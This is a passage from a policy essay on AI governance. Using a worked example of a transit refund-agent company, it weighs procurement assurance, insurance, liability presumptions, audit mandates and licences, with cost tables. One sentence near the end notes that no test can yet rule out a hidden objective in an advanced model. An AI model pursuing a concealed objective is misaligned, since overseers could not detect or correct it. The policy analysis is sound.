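Suppose a full programme of independent assurance would cost the refund company's American business $300,000 a year. The business makes $600,000 a year in profit from sales to public transit agencies. Without assurance, there is a 40% chance that officials will notice the missing proof and end those sales, so assurance protects $240,000 of expected profit a year. It also earns a 25% discount on the company's $90,000 insurance premium, which saves $22,500.

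The company also faces a 1% chance each year of a $5 million claim that its policy doesn't cover. It has a 30% chance of losing the case if it has evidence, but a presumption raises that chance to 60% if it doesn't. Assurance therefore saves an average of 0.01 × (0.60 − 0.30) × $5 million = $15,000 a year. This saving doesn't overlap with the discount because the policy doesn't cover the claim.

| Yearly benefit of assurance | 40% chance of checking | 50% chance of checking | No public sales |
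|---|---|---|---|
| Public sales protected | $240,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Premium saving | $22,500 | $22,500 | $22,500 |
| Lower expected liability | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $277,500 | $337,500 | $37,500 |
| Worth $300,000? | No | Yes | No |

Public sales make up 86% of the $277,500 benefit, so the result depends mostly on how often officials check. Each percentage point added to the chance of a check is worth $6,000, and assurance pays for itself once that chance passes 43.75%. With procurement alone, the chance would have to pass 50%, so the discount and the presumption change the company's decision only if it is between those two figures. Doubling the chance of a claim would add only $15,000, which is too little to make assurance pay for itself, but making assurance 8% cheaper would be enough.

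Without sales to public bodies, assurance is worth an eighth of what it costs the company. The company might still pay $30,000 for a single audit if that earned the same insurance discount and the same protection in court.

The table treats the instruments as separate, but supporters of the chain expect each to strengthen the others. Suppose the presumption also doubles the chance that a company without evidence loses the claims its policy covers. Its insurer would then expect to pay out $120,000 a year instead of $60,000, and would raise the premium from $90,000 to $180,000. A company with evidence would still pay $67,500, so the premium saving would grow to $112,500 and the total gain to $367,500. The company would then buy assurance even if officials checked only 40% of the time. The larger premium saving depends on the insurer asking for evidence, and many don't. A company with no public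 sales would still gain only $127,500.

Requiring insurance can also make officials' checks more effective. A busy official may not read an audit report, but can easily see whether a bidder has attached proof of AI cover. If officials check for cover 90% of the time, and no insurer will cover the company without assurance, skipping assurance puts at least $540,000 of expected profit at risk. If even one insurer sells the cover without asking for evidence of assurance, the figure falls back to $240,000.

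### How the instruments can undermine one another

If an insurer excludes AI from a company's policy, the company can't show a buyer the cover the buyer requires. The buyer must then drop the requirement or lose the bidder. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for exclusions quickly, so that companies know whether they need a specialist policy. But even specialist policies cover far less than the sums at stake in the largest lawsuits over AI. If a contract doesn't specify an amount of cover, a large developer could comply with a token policy, but a contract that requires billions might attract no bidders.

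Brundage and colleagues think insurance is better suited to the operational risks of using AI than to the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models, but their proposed requirement would fall on the developers of those models. A requirement for explicit cover makes more sense for a supplier like the refund company, whose likely losses fit within available policies.

A narrow exclusion can increase the demand for evidence. Suppose a policy excludes losses caused by a fault in the underlying model but covers the company's own mistakes. To determine which caused a loss, the insurer may have to rerun the passenger's messages on the model without the company's instructions, and examine those instructions. Trout and colleagues consider such an exclusion effectively unenforceable without logs, so the insurer would have its own reason to require them.

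Safe harbours can reduce the demand for insurance. If certification brought complete immunity, the refund company would save its whole $90,000 premium and the $30,000 a year it expects to lose on uncovered claims. With the $240,000 from public sales, assurance would be worth $360,000, so the company would buy it. But no insurer would then monitor the company after certification, and the people it harmed would get nothing. Trout and colleagues warn against replacing liability insurance with this kind of immunity. Wahl reports that Partnership on AI has similar doubts about a blanket exemption, partly because methods for evaluating AI are still immature. Brundage and colleagues think protection is most justified when users deliberately misuse a model in ways that even best practice could not plausibly prevent.

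Harsher presumptions could drive insurers out of the market, especially if the rules change without warning. Suppose an insurer has sold 1,000 policies at $90,000 each to companies without good records, and expects to pay out $60 million. A court ruling then doubles the companies' chance of losing each claim. The insurer now expects to pay $120 million but has collected only $90 million. The US market for general liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because of unexpected changes in legal doctrine, according to Trout and colleagues. A legislature can reduce this risk by listing the required records and announcing the rule at least a year before it applies, so that insurers can change their prices or require clients to keep the records.

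If the buyer, the insurer and the court all accept the same certificate, the company pays for one assessment instead of three, but an error in that assessment misleads all three parties. Suppose any one assessment would miss a dangerous fault 20% of the time. Three separate assessments with independent errors would all miss it only 0.8% of the time. Real assessors share some blind spots, so the true difference would be smaller.

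The market is already moving this way. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC combines a standard, audits and insurance. If AIUC's standard leaves out an important test, its auditors may not run it and its insurance price may not reflect the risk.

Saparning expects companies to try to cheat, and would attach a digital fingerprint to every document behind a certificate. This would expose anyone who altered a test report later, but it can't show that the report was true when the company filed it or that the test measured the right thing. He would also let authorities revoke a certificate and notify everyone at once. That is useful if the agent becomes dangerous, but after a mistaken revocation the company would lose its customers and its insurance on the same day. Saparning expects the body that controls certification to become indispensable and to profit from it, which would leave it with little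 reason to correct a weak standard.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, some American insurers covered securities built from risky mortgages, trusting assessments they couldn't check. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* recounts how these insurers spread the losses instead of limiting them. Some needed government bailouts. Buyers, insurers and courts can reduce the danger of trusting a bad assessment by sharing the raw evidence and reaching their own conclusions. The refund company would keep one set of logs and test results, but a transit agency could still test the agent with its own fraudulent claims, and an insurer could hire its own testers to attack it.

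### Audit mandates and licences

A government could instead order operators to get audits, or forbid them to run certain systems without a licence.

| | Three instruments together | Audit mandate | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Operators with buyers who check, a need for insurance or a fear of lawsuits | Every operator the law names | Every operator the law names |
| Speed | Buyers can start with the next contract; insurers and courts take longer | Needs a law, standards and enough auditors | Also needs officials who can judge applications |
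| Cost | Mostly on suppliers to demanding buyers | On every operator covered, including safe ones | Highest, because it adds delays and wrongful refusals |
| Catastrophic risk | Weak if operators can't pay and insurers exclude the loss | Can find a danger, but may not stop it | Can stop a system before it harms anyone |

The best argument for a mandate is that it can reach developers over which buyers have little influence. Brundage and colleagues point out that some leading developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, are in this position because they do not prioritise selling to outside customers. But a mandate will cover them only if lawmakers choose the right threshold. Illinois's audit law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it would miss one that has a dangerous model but sells nothing.

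A mandate can also waste money. Suppose a programme would cost each of 1,000 operators $300,000, and would prevent $1 million of harm at each of the 100 most dangerous and $50,000 at each of the others. Requiring it of everyone would cost $300 million and prevent $145 million of harm. Requiring it of only the 100 most dangerous would cost $30 million and prevent $100 million. Public buyers could be equally selective, but if only 30 of those 100 sold to government, buyers would prevent just $30 million of harm. A targeted mandate is therefore better when lawmakers can identify the dangerous operators in advance, but when they can't, buyers and insurers who look at each system separately may waste less.

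Mandates also need standards to audit against. Brundage and colleagues note that existing rules contain few substantive safety standards. They mention a proposal for governments to set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies find efficient ways to stay below it.

The best argument for the three instruments is that people can start using them now and adjust them as they learn. CSIS observes that Congress debated cybersecurity from the mid-1990s into the 2020s and passed only narrow laws, while insurers' requirements shaped what companies did. It calls insurance the only regulator that kept pace with the technology. But it also says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify clients' security. Public buyers can act faster, and so can a government that already has the legal power it needs. In 2026, for example, the Trump administration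 used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models without waiting for a new AI law.

Licences are most useful against catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo a disaster or collect more than the operator owns. Trout replies that insurers manage disasters well when they knowingly cover them. If they refuse to cover AI catastrophes, he suggests that the government could make them offer it through a shared pool. That might work, and one of America's nuclear insurers is such a pool, but it would itself be a mandate. Licensing is also limited because officials can't reliably judge some of the most important dangers. Since no test can yet rule out a hidden objective, they would have to refuse every advanced model or approve some on incomplete evidence. If they approved a model, they could still limit what it may do and withdraw the licence after a serious incident.

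Governments can change their approach over time. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with fires from electrical equipment. No law required its safety mark at first, but insurers, retailers and wholesale buyers came to expect it, and building codes later relied on it. In 1996, Underwriters Laboratories published a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking, and the US electrical code required the devices from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, according to Trout and colleagues, though other improvements probably helped.

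Public buyers could similarly find out which tests of refund agents predict real mistakes before lawmakers require those tests of everyone. That approach makes sense when early mistakes cost a few thousand dollars and people can correct them. It is much riskier for the few developers whose models could cause a catastrophe, so a mandate for them should not wait for buyers and insurers to finish experimenting.
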